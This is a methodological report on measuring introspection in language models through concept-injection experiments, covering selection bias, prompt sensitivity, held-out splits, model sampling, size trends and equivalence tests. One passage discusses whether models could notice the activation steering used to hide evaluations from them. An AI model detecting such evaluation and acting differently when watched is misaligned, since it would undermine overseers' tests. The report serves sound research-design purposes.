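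Lindsey then kept the best layer and strength 2, and tested Opus 4.1 on 50 words from each of five categories: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Only five of these 250 words (cameras, mirrors, phones, trees and peace) were on the list used for the search. The model succeeded on some words in every category, so the setting works for words that weren't used to choose it. This mostly answers the concern that the search produced the effect. It doesn't correct the 20% figure, because countries and famous people come from a different population than the original words. Reporting the rate for abstract nouns, the best of the five categories, as the model's ability would introduce another selection effect.

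The category test covered only Opus 4.1. Lindsey compares the other models at each one's best layer and strength, which inflates their success rates, especially those of weak models. A model with a true success rate of 2% at each of 40 settings would score about 7% at its best setting by chance. The false-positive rate he subtracts is not inflated in this way, because control trials have no layer or strength to choose. The comparison is therefore biased towards finding an ability, which makes the base models' failure more convincing.

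*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses layer 37 and strength 4 for most of its experiments with Gemma 3 27B. Macar and colleagues chose this setting because it gave the highest rate of detecting and naming the concept, apparently on the same 500 concepts they went on to study. Reusing the concepts matters little when there are so many. Even picking the best of 40 independent settings, each with a standard error of 1.5 points, would inflate the best rate by only about 3 points, and settings tested on the same concepts would inflate it less.

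Macar and colleagues held out 100 concepts from training their additional vector, then used those concepts both to choose its layer and to test it. The gain of 74.7 points in detection is therefore the best of several results on the test set. Choosing the best layer can't explain a gain that large, and detection improved across a broad range of layers, but the exact figure is probably a little high. Choosing the layer on 50 of the held-out concepts and reporting the result for the other 50 would have avoided this inflation.

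Lederman and Mahowald report their whole sweep of Qwen3-235B, so any selection is easy to see. For Llama 3.1 405B, however, they tried nine strengths and kept four for the main results. They kept a strength only if, among other conditions, its detection rate reached at least 25% at its best layer. This rule selects on the outcome, so the main Llama results cover only strengths at which the model detects injections fairly often. An appendix shows the excluded low strengths. A rule based on another measure, such as how coherent the answers are or how strongly the vector changes unrelated text, would exclude unsuitable strengths without selecting on the detection rate.

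### Average and peak scores

Researchers can average over the sweep instead of picking the best setting, but the average may then be a poor measure of what the model can do. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reports both figures. Before any training, Llama 3B located the injected sentence 14.4% of the time on average and 100% of the time at its best setting, compared with 10% for guessing. Hahami and colleagues tested every third layer at four strengths, which makes 40 settings for a model with 28 layers. Two settings at 100% and 38 at chance would average 14.5%, so these results are compatible with an ability that works at very few settings.

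The peak score can support a claim that the ability exists. A model that guesses would get ten trials in a row right once in ten billion attempts, so a search over 40 settings would almost never produce a perfect score by chance. How precisely the peak measures the true rate depends on the number of trials, and the paper's appendices disagree about that number. One describes ten trials per setting, and another describes ten for each of 50 concepts. With only ten trials, a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as 48%, after allowing for the search.

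Another result in the same paper is a reason for caution about the 100%. With five sentences instead of ten, which should be easier, the peak for Llama 3B was only about 65%. That sweep included the same four strengths as the ten-sentence sweep, plus two more, and Hahami and colleagues averaged over 1,000 concept vectors. The gap could be due to a different prompt, different concepts, or a small number of trials behind the 100%. Testing the best setting again on new concepts would settle which figure is closer to the true rate.

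The 14.4% average depends on the grid as much as on the model. Adding 40 more settings at which Llama 3B only guesses would cut it to 12.2% without changing the model. The average is more useful for comparing different models, or the same model before and after training, on one grid. Training left Llama 3B's peak at 100% but raised its average to 34.7%, which means the model became accurate at more settings or improved at settings where it had been weak.

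An average can also hide results that point in opposite directions. In another test, the model had to choose which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, so guessing gives 50%. Before training, Llama 1B averaged 30.2% across settings and reached only 49.9% at its best one. At many settings it consistently chose the weaker injection. In one training condition, the average rose to 52.2% and the peak to 100%. That average is close to the guessing rate even though it includes at least one setting where the model was always right and others where it was wrong at least half the time. A plot of accuracy at every setting shows these differences.

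### Prompts as a further sample

A claim that a model detects injections is rarely meant to apply to only one wording of the question, so studies need to sample prompts in the same way as concepts. Most studies instead treat the wording as a fixed part of the experimental setup.

*Latent Introspection* has the broadest published test of prompts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues kept the injection layers and strength fixed in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and combined four descriptions of the intervention with six background-document options, for 24 conditions. The descriptions were a correct statement that the researcher injects concepts into the model's activations, a false statement that the weights were fine-tuned, a vague remark that some concept might be more salient, and a poetic one about echoes. The document options included an explanation of how a model could introspect, a history of introspection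 in psychology, a cheerful text about balcony gardening, meaningless Latin filler of similar length, and no document.

Accuracy was the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and of "no" without one, so a model that ignores the injection scores 50%. With the correct description and no document, accuracy was 50.1%. With the vague description and the Latin filler, it was 84%. Accuracy for prompts with the correct description ranged from 42% to 70%. Some conditions, such as the poetic document, fell below 50%, meaning that an injection made "yes" less likely. A study that used only one of these prompts could have reported no ability, a strong ability, or an effect in the wrong direction.

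No document was best for every description. The document explaining introspection raised accuracy by 20 to 32 points with the two descriptions that named a mechanism, while the Latin filler had little effect with them. With the vague description, every document helped, and the filler helped most. Testing the descriptions with only one document and the documents with only one description would not have revealed this pattern. The explanatory document helped this Qwen model but lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, so the best prompt also differs between models.

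The model detected injections best with one prompt and identified the injected concept best with another. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured identification by mutual information, which is how much the model's guess reduces uncertainty about which of the nine concepts they injected. The highest value, 1.66 bits out of a possible 3.17, came from the poetic description with the text on human introspection, and they report that identification was strongest where detection was at chance. "Up to 84% accuracy and up to 1.66 bits" would therefore combine results from different prompts. The paper labels the 1.66 bits as the maximum over 24 conditions and also gives 1.05 bits for the correct description with the explanatory document, so readers can see the effect of selecting the best condition.

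The 24 conditions combine four descriptions with six documents, so they are not independent. Across conditions, accuracy in identifying the concept correlated with sensitivity to injection at r = 0.68. Treating the conditions as independent would give a p-value of about 0.0003. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues instead shuffled whole descriptions and whole documents in all 17,280 possible ways and counted how often the correlation was at least as strong, which gave p = 0.007. For a claim about new descriptions, the sample size is only four. The 95% t interval for the average over four descriptions extends 1.6 standard deviations on either side, which is ±16 points if the averages for individual descriptions have a standard deviation of 10 points.

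Macar and colleagues tested seven variants of the prompt on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. Detection rates were moderate, with no false positives, for the original wording, a version that let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and a sceptical version that said injections would occur on only 20% of trials. Requiring a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen. In both models, detection was lower and false positives were more common when the prompt did not mention injection or described injected thoughts as strong associations.

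Macar and colleagues conclude that detection is robust across prompts, whereas Lederman and Mahowald, who studied one of the same models, call the experiment "highly prompt-sensitive". The results conflict less than these descriptions. Detection survived several rewordings that still explained the injection, but it changed a good deal when the prompt omitted the explanation or had a different subject or length.

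All seven variants also used the same layer and strength. For Gemma, at least, these came from a sweep, presumably run with the original prompt, which would give that prompt an advantage. A prompt with a rigid answer format might work better at another layer. A fair comparison would either repeat the search for each prompt, with the same number of settings, or use a layer and strength chosen without using any of the seven prompts.

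### The best prompt or the average prompt

The result from the best prompt is the right one to report when the claim is about what a model *can* do, provided the researcher tests that prompt again on new concepts. A model that detects injections with one wording has the ability, even if twenty other wordings fail to bring it out. The best prompt's result is also the right one to report when the ability would be a problem. For example, researchers have proposed using activation steering to keep models from noticing that they are being evaluated. A developer who relies on this needs to know whether any plausible prompt lets the model notice the steering.

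Results from the best prompt are a misleading guide to what a model *does*. Someone using a model's reports to monitor its internal states will ask in one particular way and needs the success rate for that wording. If users will word the question themselves, the relevant rate is the average over their wordings, and the worst results matter too.

An average over prompts is meaningful only if the prompts represent something. The average over the 24 conditions of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gives a text about gardening as much weight as an explanation of introspection. This suits their purpose of separating the effect of a document's content from that of its length, but the average doesn't estimate how the model responds to ordinary questions. To estimate that, a researcher could collect wordings from twenty people who have seen the task but not the results, or have a language model paraphrase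 the question and then choose paraphrases at random.

A paper that reports one main number should give the rate for a prompt fixed before the test, along with the range across other prompts. It can then add the rate for the best prompt, labelled as the best of however many were tried.

### A split with 100 concepts

The simplest remedy for selection is to choose the setting on some concepts and measure the rate on others:

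1. Divide the concepts at random into a search set and a test set. Keep near-synonyms and plurals on the same side.
2. Run the sweep on the search set only, including any search over prompts.
3. Choose a setting by a rule written down beforehand, such as the largest difference between the hit rate and the false-positive rate, with ties going to the lower strength.
4. Fix the layer, strength, prompt, grader and rule for excluding answers.
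5. Run the test set once, with new control trials, and report that result whatever it is.
6. Publish the whole sweep as well, with the number of trials and excluded answers at each setting.

With 100 concepts, a reasonable division is 40 for the search and 60 for the test.

| Stage | Concepts | Settings | Trials per concept at each setting | Injection trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 40 | 40 | 1 | 1,600 |
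| Test | 60 | 1 | 5 | 300 |

If the true rate is 10% at every setting, the best setting in the search will average about 21%, but the test will average 10%, with a margin of about ±5 points at an intraclass correlation of 0.35. If the researcher had used all 100 concepts for the search and reported the best setting's rate, the expected result would have been 17%. The ordinary Wilson interval for 17 out of 100 is 11% to 26%, which excludes the true rate.

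If one setting has a true rate of 30% and the rest have 10%, the search finds it about 85% of the time, and the test then measures its rate to within about 8 points. In the remaining cases, the researcher tests a worse setting and reports about 10%. A split therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen setting's rate, but that setting may not be the model's best. For a claim about what a model can do, missing the best setting is a safer error than overstating the rate.

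Researchers who don't want to give up 40 concepts can choose a setting on the first 50 concepts and test it on the other 50, then swap the halves and average the two test results. Every concept contributes to the estimate, and each is tested at a setting chosen without it. If the two searches lead to different settings, the average describes the search procedure rather than a single setting.

Researchers can also take the setting from another study. Lederman and Mahowald took their strengths for Qwen from an open-source replication by Neev Parikh. A borrowed setting may not be the best one for a new model or prompt, but it doesn't inflate the result if the concepts are new.

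### When the concepts can't be split

A study with nine or twenty concepts may be too small to divide. The researcher can still test whether the best result exceeds what a search would produce by chance, using a permutation test of the maximum. For a study that pairs every injection trial with a control trial, the steps are:

1. Compute the difference between the hit rate and the false-positive rate at each setting, and record the largest.
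2. For each concept, toss a coin. On heads, swap the labels "injection" and "control" for all of that concept's trials, at every setting.
3. Compute the differences again and record the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the largest difference is at least as big as the real one.

Every shuffle repeats the search over prompts, layers and strengths, so the test accounts for the number of settings searched. Swapping a concept's labels at all settings together preserves the correlation between the settings. For identification, a researcher can instead shuffle the injected words among the answers, using the same shuffle at every setting.

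The other method is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of settings. In the first example, a researcher might test whether the best setting exceeds a known rate of 10%. Ten successes in 50 trials give p = 0.025 for a single setting and 0.98 after correcting for 40 settings. The corrected p-value falls below 0.05 only with at least 13 successes, or 26%. The correction needs no extra computation, but it is too strict when the settings are strongly correlated.

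Both methods show only whether at least one setting works. The rate at the best setting is still inflated, so a paper should report it as the highest of 40 rates, not as the model's detection rate.

### Registering the plan

All of these corrections depend on knowing how many things the researcher tried. A reader can count the layers in a published plot but can't see which prompts the researcher tried and dropped, or whether the grading instructions changed after the first answers came in. Preregistration addresses this by having the researcher, before running the test, deposit a dated plan that nobody can alter afterwards, for example on the Open Science Framework, a free site for research plans and data.

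For a concept injection study, the plan can fit on a page:

- the source of the concepts, the random seed for the split, and the number of trials per concept
- the settings and prompts in the search, and the rule for choosing among them
- the grader's instructions and the treatment of garbled or uncertain answers
- the main outcome, the test or interval, and the result that would count against the claim

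When studying a new phenomenon, a researcher can't plan the search in detail and should be free to try anything. The plan needs to cover only the test, and the researcher can write it after the search has ended. But injection trials on an open model are easy to run, so someone could run the test privately and register the plan afterwards. A researcher can make this harder by having a colleague draw the test concepts after the plan is public. If the study later departs from the plan, because a grader fails or a layer produces only garbled text, the paper can report the planned and changed analyses side by side.

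## How many models, sizes and families

Testing one model on new concepts, with the settings fixed in advance, gives a trustworthy detection rate for that model, but another model may behave quite differently. In *Latent Introspection*, a document explaining how a model could introspect helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B detect injections. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then repeated the experiment on two larger models. The table shows accuracy with the prompt that correctly describes the injection, where chance is 50%. Numbers without a named source are this report's calculations.

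| Model | Accuracy without a document | With the explanatory document | Correlation between detection and identification across 24 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% | 0.68 (p = 0.007) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% | 0.19 (p = 0.48) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% | 0.23 (p = 0.32) |

The document that helped both Qwen models halved Llama's accuracy, to 37.9%, and raised its false-positive rate to 97%. Together these figures imply a hit rate of about 73%, so Llama was less likely to answer "yes" with an injection than without one.

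The original finding replicated only partly, even in the larger Qwen model. In the 32B model, the explanation of introspection helped far more than any other text. In the 72B model, every document helped, and accuracy with a document ranged from 79% to 94%. Researchers who tested only the 32B model could have concluded that information about how introspection might work is what helps models detect injections, but this holds for only one of the three models.

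The correlations are harder to interpret. In the 32B model, prompts that improved detection also improved identification, which suggested that both draw on a common capacity. Neither larger model showed a significant correlation, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say that the link may depend on the model. But a significant result in one model and non-significant results in two others don't show that the models differ. Comparing the 32B model's correlation of 0.68 directly with the larger models' 0.23 and 0.19 gives p = 0.05 and p = 0.04, respectively. Both tests treat the 24 prompts as independent, which they are not, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than these p-values indicate.

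### What agreement among models supports

Suppose a researcher tests k models and all of them show an effect. By the same reasoning as for clean control trials, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the share of models that would show it is

lower bound = 0.05^(1/k)

The last column of the table gives the bound when one model fails.

| Models tested | Lower bound if all show the effect | If all but one do |
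|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 3% |
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 9 | 72% | 57% |

Two models can both show an effect that most models lack. To show that at least 95% of models have the effect, a researcher would need to test 59 models and find it in every one.

These bounds assume a random sample of models, and no introspection study has one. Models from one company share training data, architecture and post-training methods, so a second model from the same family adds less information than one from another family. The formula for effective sample size applies here too. If the correlation between models of one family is 0.5, nine models from a single family are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and the bound falls from 72% to roughly 19%. Nine models from three families are equivalent to 4.5, and the bound is about 51%. The 0.5 is only an illustration, since nobody has estimated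 this correlation for introspection, and a cautious researcher can count families instead of models.

Different families are not fully independent either. They learn from much of the same web text, and some developers train their models on the answers of other companies' models. Text about introspection experiments, including published answers from Claude, may also end up in later models' training data.

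Researchers also tend to choose models that do well on the task. Gemma 3 27B, the main model in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, did best among open models of similar size. It is therefore a good choice for studying how detection works, but its success is weak evidence of how common the ability is.

Published studies report yes-or-no detection in at least seven open models without special training for the task: Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemma 3 27B and OLMo 3.1 32B. Seven independent successes would give a bound of 65%, but the models come from four families, and counting each family as one success gives 47%. Even 47% is too high if other teams tried a model, saw no detection and didn't publish.

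### Claims about size

Many papers suggest that introspection improves as models grow. If size had no effect, the scores of three models would still rise with size one time in six. The chance is one in 24 for four models and one in 120 for five. These probabilities double if the researcher would also have reported a falling trend.

Requiring a perfect order is strict, because measurement error can swap two models with similar scores. If the researcher also accepts one swap between neighbours, a trend arises by chance 17% of the time with four sizes, 4% with five, and 0.8% with six. Three sizes are therefore too few for a claim about size, and five or six are much better than four.

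Lindsey tested nine production Claude models, and the only sign that introspection is related to capability is that Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best. If the ranking were random, these two would take the top two places one time in 36. But they are successive versions of one model, and if they are counted as one, they would come first by chance one time in eight. Lindsey suggests that introspection benefits from general improvements in a model, but he can't say whether the differences between models come from pretraining, post-training or both.

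The advantage of the two Opus models also depends on the experiment. When Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, all the models could name the concept and still repeat the sentence at rates well above chance. When he told models to think about a word while writing something else, the word's representation grew stronger in every model he tested.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* compares six open models from two families, using each model's best layer and injection strength. In a localisation test with five sentences, where guessing gives 20%, the 1B Llama model reached at most 20%, the 3B model about 65% and the 8B model about 88%. Three of Google's Gemma 4 models show a clearer trend on another task, choosing which of two sentences received the stronger injection. With abstract concepts, the 2B, 4B and 26B models reached about 85%, 90% and 95%.

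Each of these results puts three models in perfect order. Both would occur by chance one time in 36 if Hahami and colleagues had chosen the two measures beforehand. But they had two tasks and two sets of concepts, and highlight the combination where the Gemma trend is clearest. With four independent measures, at least one would show a perfect rising order by chance 52% of the time. The four measures are probably correlated, so the real figure is lower. Hahami and colleagues describe the overall trend as not strictly monotonic.

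Reporting only the best result from a sweep can also hide a size trend. With ten sentences, the untrained 3B and 8B Llama models both reached 100% at their best setting, so this measure can't rank them. Their averages over the whole sweep were 14.4% and 16.8%, against 9.6% for the 1B model. In the original version of the localisation test, which used one relative depth and one strength for all models, accuracy also rose with size from about 1 billion parameters. Using a single setting avoids the ceiling, but that setting may suit the larger models better.

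Training reversed the order. In Hahami and colleagues' best training condition, the 1B model averaged 60.6%, the 3B model 34.7% and the 8B model 28.3%. These are single runs, and the recipe may just suit the smallest model. Still, they show that a small model's low score before training doesn't mean it is too small for the task.

Another study found that training helped larger models more. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an adapter that makes a model report behaviours it learned in earlier fine-tuning. Across three Qwen3 models, accuracy on held-out behaviours rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, all three stayed below 10%, and the larger models were no more likely to report their behaviours. The two studies differ in task and model family, so they don't contradict each other. Together they show that introspection can improve with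 size in trained models but not in untrained ones, or the reverse.

### What else changes with size

Even if introspection scores rise consistently over many model sizes, they may improve for reasons other than better self-access. Larger models also follow instructions better, know more and are often newer. A small model may fail a localisation test because it doesn't understand the question or can't keep track of ten numbered sentences. Researchers can check this with a question in the same format whose answer is visible in the text, such as which sentence mentions an animal. If accuracy on that question also rises with size, the introspection trend alone isn't enough evidence of better self-access.

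A model can report on itself accurately by using general knowledge, without any access to its internal states. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compares models' choices with their own reports of their preferences, in models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Before any training on preferences, the reports of every model larger than 0.6 billion parameters matched its choices better than chance, and the match improved with size. The study attributes this to common sense, since a model can use general knowledge of what most people would prefer both to choose and to describe its choices. Randomly generated preferences are a fairer test of the effect of size because common sense can't predict them. For these preferences, signs of accurate reports appeared only at 32 billion parameters.

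Models in one family may also differ in more than size. The Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters are from release 3.2, while the one with 8 billion is from release 3.1. The largest Gemma 4 model in Hahami and colleagues' comparison is a mixture of experts, which uses only 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. By active parameters, it is the same size as the next smaller model.

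It's also hard to give models of different sizes the same injection. Hahami and colleagues used the same list of vector lengths for every model, but a vector of length 10 may be large compared with one model's activations and small compared with another's. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues set the strength to 20 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 10 in Qwen2.5-72B and 2.5 in Llama 3.3 70B. Rubin and colleagues caution that even vectors scaled to each network's own activations may disturb two networks to different degrees. Layers are also hard to match across models. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of eight open models, notes that layers with the same number don't necessarily do the same job in different architectures.

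### Rankings that change with the task

A ranking of models also depends on which kind of introspection the researcher measures. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, built Introspect-Bench, a set of four tasks about a model's own outputs. It involves no injections, so it can include commercial models. The tasks are:

- predicting a particular word of its own answer, such as the third, without writing the answer first
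- predicting which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step
- recognising which of several paraphrased questions led to an answer it gave
- writing ten clues for a secret word, from which a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word

None of the ten models in the results table is best at every task. Llama 3.3 70B leads on the first two tasks, Grok 4.1 Fast on paraphrases and GPT-4o on clues. The rank correlations between pairs of tasks range from −0.48 to 0.58, and none is significant, because with ten models a correlation has to exceed about 0.65. Anyone claiming that one model is more introspective than another therefore has to say on which task.

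Some of these differences are within measurement error. The word-prediction task has 200 prompts, which gives each score a margin of about ±7 points, and the six best models score within five points of each other. The clue task is too easy to separate the models, since all of them score above 90%.

Only three models in the table have a size in their name. Their average scores fall as size increases, from 66.7% for Llama 3.3 70B to 65.1% for Qwen3 235B and 55.8% for Hermes 4 405B. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because three scores would steadily rise or fall with size a third of the time by chance. The models also come from different developers, so they differ in more than size.

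Naphade and colleagues also found that, on average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). A generally more capable model should predict every model better, including itself, so this comparison partly corrects for capability. The result doesn't show that a model inspects an internal state, because two models can also differ in what they have learned about their own typical answers.

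### Post-training as a separate dimension

Two models can have the same size and pretraining but differ in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Lindsey could compare such pairs because the "helpful-only" Claude variants, which are trained to avoid refusals, start from the same pretrained networks as the production models. Among the helpful-only variants, those of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 named injected concepts significantly more often than they made false claims. Some older production models had been reluctant to take part in the exercise, so a low score for an older model may reflect reluctance rather than a lack of ability.

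Base models fail the yes-or-no test in another way, by claiming an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed an injection in about 40% of injection trials and 42.3% of control trials. The finished Gemma model gave no false positives. Comparing hit rates alone could have made the base model look better.

To compare models that differ in their readiness to say "yes", researchers can use a measure from signal detection theory:

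d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. If only a model's general tendency to answer "yes" increases, both rates rise and d′ stays the same. d′ rises when the model separates the two kinds of trial better. For the Gemma base model, d′ is about zero.

Macar and colleagues produced one of the largest effects in the literature by removing from Gemma the direction in activation space linked to refusals. At strength 2, the hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false-positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. Four other models of 8 to 32 billion parameters gave similar results. The altered Gemma has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.8. If the original model had the same d′ and a hit rate of 10.8%, its false-positive rate would be about 0.1%, which would look like zero in an ordinary set of control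 trials. The change may therefore have made Gemma more likely to report injections without making it better at detecting them. That fits Macar and colleagues' view that the usual test brings out only part of the ability.

OLMo's developer publishes a checkpoint after each stage of training, so researchers can compare the stages. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the base model had a high false-positive rate. The hit rate was 11.5 points below the false-positive rate after the model was trained to imitate good answers, and 9.8 points above it after preference training with DPO.

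Official checkpoints differ in many ways at once, so Macar and colleagues' own adapters are a better test. DPO worked even when they applied it directly to the base model, with a difference of 8.4 points. The difference fell to 0.6 points when they shuffled which answer the training data marked as better, and to −21.8 when they reversed the labels. These controls support the claim that learning from correct comparisons matters more than additional training in itself. DPO also enabled detection in the Gemma base model, so the finding covers two families.

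Whether pretraining alone is enough for introspection depends on the task. In Rubin and colleagues' localisation test with nine sentences, OLMo 3 32B was still at chance (11.1%) after 8.4 billion training tokens. The released base model, which had no post-training, reached 89.6%, so the ability to report a location developed during pretraining.

A likely reason for the difference is that in the localisation task, the model is told that a sentence may have been altered and can answer only with a number. In the yes-or-no test, it also has to say "no" when nothing was injected. A base model just continues the text plausibly, and in a story about injected thoughts, "yes" is as plausible as "no". But the two studies also used different layers, injection strengths and prompts, and Rubin and colleagues say that their result doesn't directly test the DPO finding. Giving both tasks to the same OLMo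 checkpoints, with the same injections, would show whether the task explains the difference.

Singh and colleagues give another reason to separate models by training stage. Fine-tuning for introspection shows what a researcher can induce in a model, and it may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. A results table should therefore list untrained models, production models and models fine-tuned for the task in separate rows, and a size trend should include only models at the same stage.

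### Closed models and open replications

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat Lindsey's experiment on the same models, because concept injection requires access to their activations. Anthropic hasn't released the helpful-only variants, so outsiders can't even prompt them. Studies that need only prompts can run on commercial models, but only until the company changes or withdraws them. One of the ten models in Introspect-Bench is a preview version. Lindsey ran his tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so his comparison of Claude models doesn't cover that model or later ones.

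A company could reduce this problem by running a test plan that an outside team has registered. The team would keep the test words secret until the company had fixed its settings. Researchers who use commercial models can record the exact version and date and publish every answer, so that others can regrade them even after the model is no longer available.

Replicating an experiment in open models tests whether the effect occurs outside the original model, but checking the original success rate requires a repeat on the same model. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald broadly reproduced Lindsey's detection result in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, which confirms that the effect isn't peculiar to Claude or to Anthropic's software. Their replication can't confirm the 20% success rate of Opus 4.1, and a failure in Qwen or Llama could not have refuted it.

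The details replicate less well than the basic effect. The highest rate at which the model both detected and named the concept was 13.9% in Qwen, with injection at layer 70 of 94, and 12.9% in Llama, with injection at layer 30 of 126. These rates cover only coherent answers and average over several strengths, so they are not directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%. Qwen's best layer is about three quarters of the way up the model, close to the two thirds that Lindsey found in Opus 4.1, but Llama's is only about a quarter of the way up. Llama also needed strengths of 7 to 10, while Qwen needed 3.5 to 6. A replication using Lindsey's relative layer and Qwen's strengths on Llama could have missed the effect.

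Two teams can get different results even from the same open model. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection in Singh and colleagues' tests, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a clear effect with any document. The second team also injected the concept only into an earlier part of the conversation and read the model's probabilities instead of sampling answers. These differences in prompts and measurement probably explain the disagreement. Before concluding that an effect doesn't extend to a new model, a team should use its own code to reproduce the effect in the original open model.

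Replications can also share errors. Lederman and Mahowald built on the code of an earlier open-source replication. Like Macar and colleagues, they studied Qwen3-235B. The agreement between the two studies on that model is useful for checking methods, but it adds only one model to the count. A second implementation, written from the published description alone, would guard against a mistake in shared code.

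### Designs for three budgets

With a small budget, testing one model well is better than testing three with a few trials each. The researcher can put the effort into concepts, prompts and controls, and name the model in the claim, as in "Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts", rather than generalize to all language models. If the developer has also released the base version, testing it takes little extra work and shows whether the result depends on post-training. A brief test of a second model from another family can reveal that a finding reverses, as the effect of the explanatory document did in Llama, but it can't establish how common an effect is.

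**One family at four or more sizes.** This is the smallest design for a claim about size. Gemma 3 comes in 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B versions, and Qwen3 in six sizes from 0.6B to 32B, not counting its mixtures of experts. The steps are:

1. Choose models from one release, at the same stage of post-training.
2. Give every model the same concepts and prompts.
3. Set the injection strength for each model by a rule that ignores detection, such as the highest strength at which 90% of answers to unrelated questions stay coherent.
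4. Search the same number of layers in each model, at the same relative depths, and test the chosen layer on held-out concepts.
5. Run the control question about visible text, and compare its trend with the trend for injections.
6. Estimate the change in accuracy for each doubling of the number of parameters.

Doublings are a better scale of model size than raw parameter count, because going from 1 to 2 billion parameters probably matters more than going from 26 to 27 billion.

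In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied eight models from three families. They asked each model to rate states such as happiness and focus from 0 to 9 during 100 conversations, and compared the ratings with linear probes trained to read the same states from the activations. A rating was only weakly related to the probe's reading before the question, and often just as strongly related to the probe for a different state. Neither problem improved with model size, from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

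Estimating the slope within each family prevents a difference between families from being mistaken for an effect of size. But a family with only one model contributes nothing to the slope. Martorell and Bianchi's study has only one Qwen model, so the estimate depends on four Gemma and three Llama models. The table shows how precisely different designs estimate a size trend in accuracy, assuming that individual models typically lie 10 points above or below the trend line and that every family has the same slope.

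| Design | Models | 95% margin for the change per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 at four sizes | 4 | ±12 points |
| Martorell and Bianchi's eight models | 8 | ±7 points |
| Qwen3 at six sizes | 6 | ±6 points |
| Four families at 1.7B, 8B and 32B | 12 | ±4 points |

Going from 1 to 27 billion parameters takes almost five doublings, so a margin of ±7 points per doubling adds up to about ±32 points over the whole range. A study with these eight models could therefore miss a substantial trend in accuracy. More trials per model would help only if measurement error caused much of the 10-point scatter.

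A claim about language models in general requires testing several families at matched sizes. Four families at three sizes make 12 models. With 60 test concepts and two injection trials per concept on each model, that is 1,440 trials, plus controls and the search for settings. The largest models need expensive hardware, but the number of trials is modest.

For a claim that extends to new families, the researcher should calculate one slope per family and use the t interval across families. As with training runs, this interval narrows quickly over the first few families, so adding a fifth family helps more than adding a fourth size to each of the existing ones. Families rarely offer exactly the same sizes, but an 8B model can be compared with a 7B one because the difference is only a fifth of a doubling.

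## Supporting a claim that a model cannot introspect

When injection trials and control trials give similar results, the model may lack the ability, or the study may have been too small or too narrow to find it. An ordinary significance test can't separate these explanations. With only 20 trials of each kind, most studies would miss a true detection rate of 20%, as shown earlier. A p-value above 0.05 from such a study is very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. As before, numbers without a named source are this report's calculations.

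### The equivalence test

An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. It assumes that the effect is at least as large as some margin, and the researcher claims absence only if the data rule this out. For a hit rate and a false-positive rate, the steps are:

1. Before collecting data, fix a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter for the claim.
2. Compute the observed difference d between the two rates, and its standard error SE.
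3. Test whether d is significantly below δ, which requires (δ − d)/SE to exceed 1.645.
4. Test whether d is significantly above −δ, which requires (d + δ)/SE to exceed 1.645.
5. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed.

A quicker way to get the same answer is to compute the 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, and check whether it lies entirely between −δ and δ. The level is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests has a 5% error rate. The test on the negative side matters because a model that says "yes" less often under injection also distinguishes the two kinds of trial, as Llama 3.3 70B did after reading the document about introspection.

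Suppose both true rates are about 5% and the margin is 5 points. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence, the number of independent trials of each kind is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ² = 8.57 × 0.095 / 0.0025 ≈ 326

The 1.282 gives each test a 90% chance of success, and both together an 80% chance. The first row of this table shows the interval such a study would have if it found 18 claims of detection in 326 injection trials and 15 in 326 control trials.

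| 90% interval for the difference, in points | Conclusion with a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|
| −1.9 to 3.7 | Any difference is smaller than the margin |
| −3 to 12 | Undecided |
| 0.5 to 3 | There is a difference, but it is smaller than the margin |
| 7 to 20 | There is a difference larger than the margin |

Claims in 3 of 50 injection trials and 1 of 50 control trials would give roughly the second row. That difference is not significant (p = 0.62), but a true difference of 10 points would also fit the data.

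The required number of trials rises quickly under other assumptions. A margin of 2.5 points requires 1,302 trials of each kind, and rates near 20% require 1,097 even with the 5-point margin. If the true hit rate is 7%, two points above the false-positive rate, a study with 326 trials of each kind succeeds just under half the time. The figure of 326 also assumes that the injection trials are independent, which means using 326 concepts with one trial each. With ten trials per concept and an intraclass correlation of 0.35, the study needs about 136 concepts.

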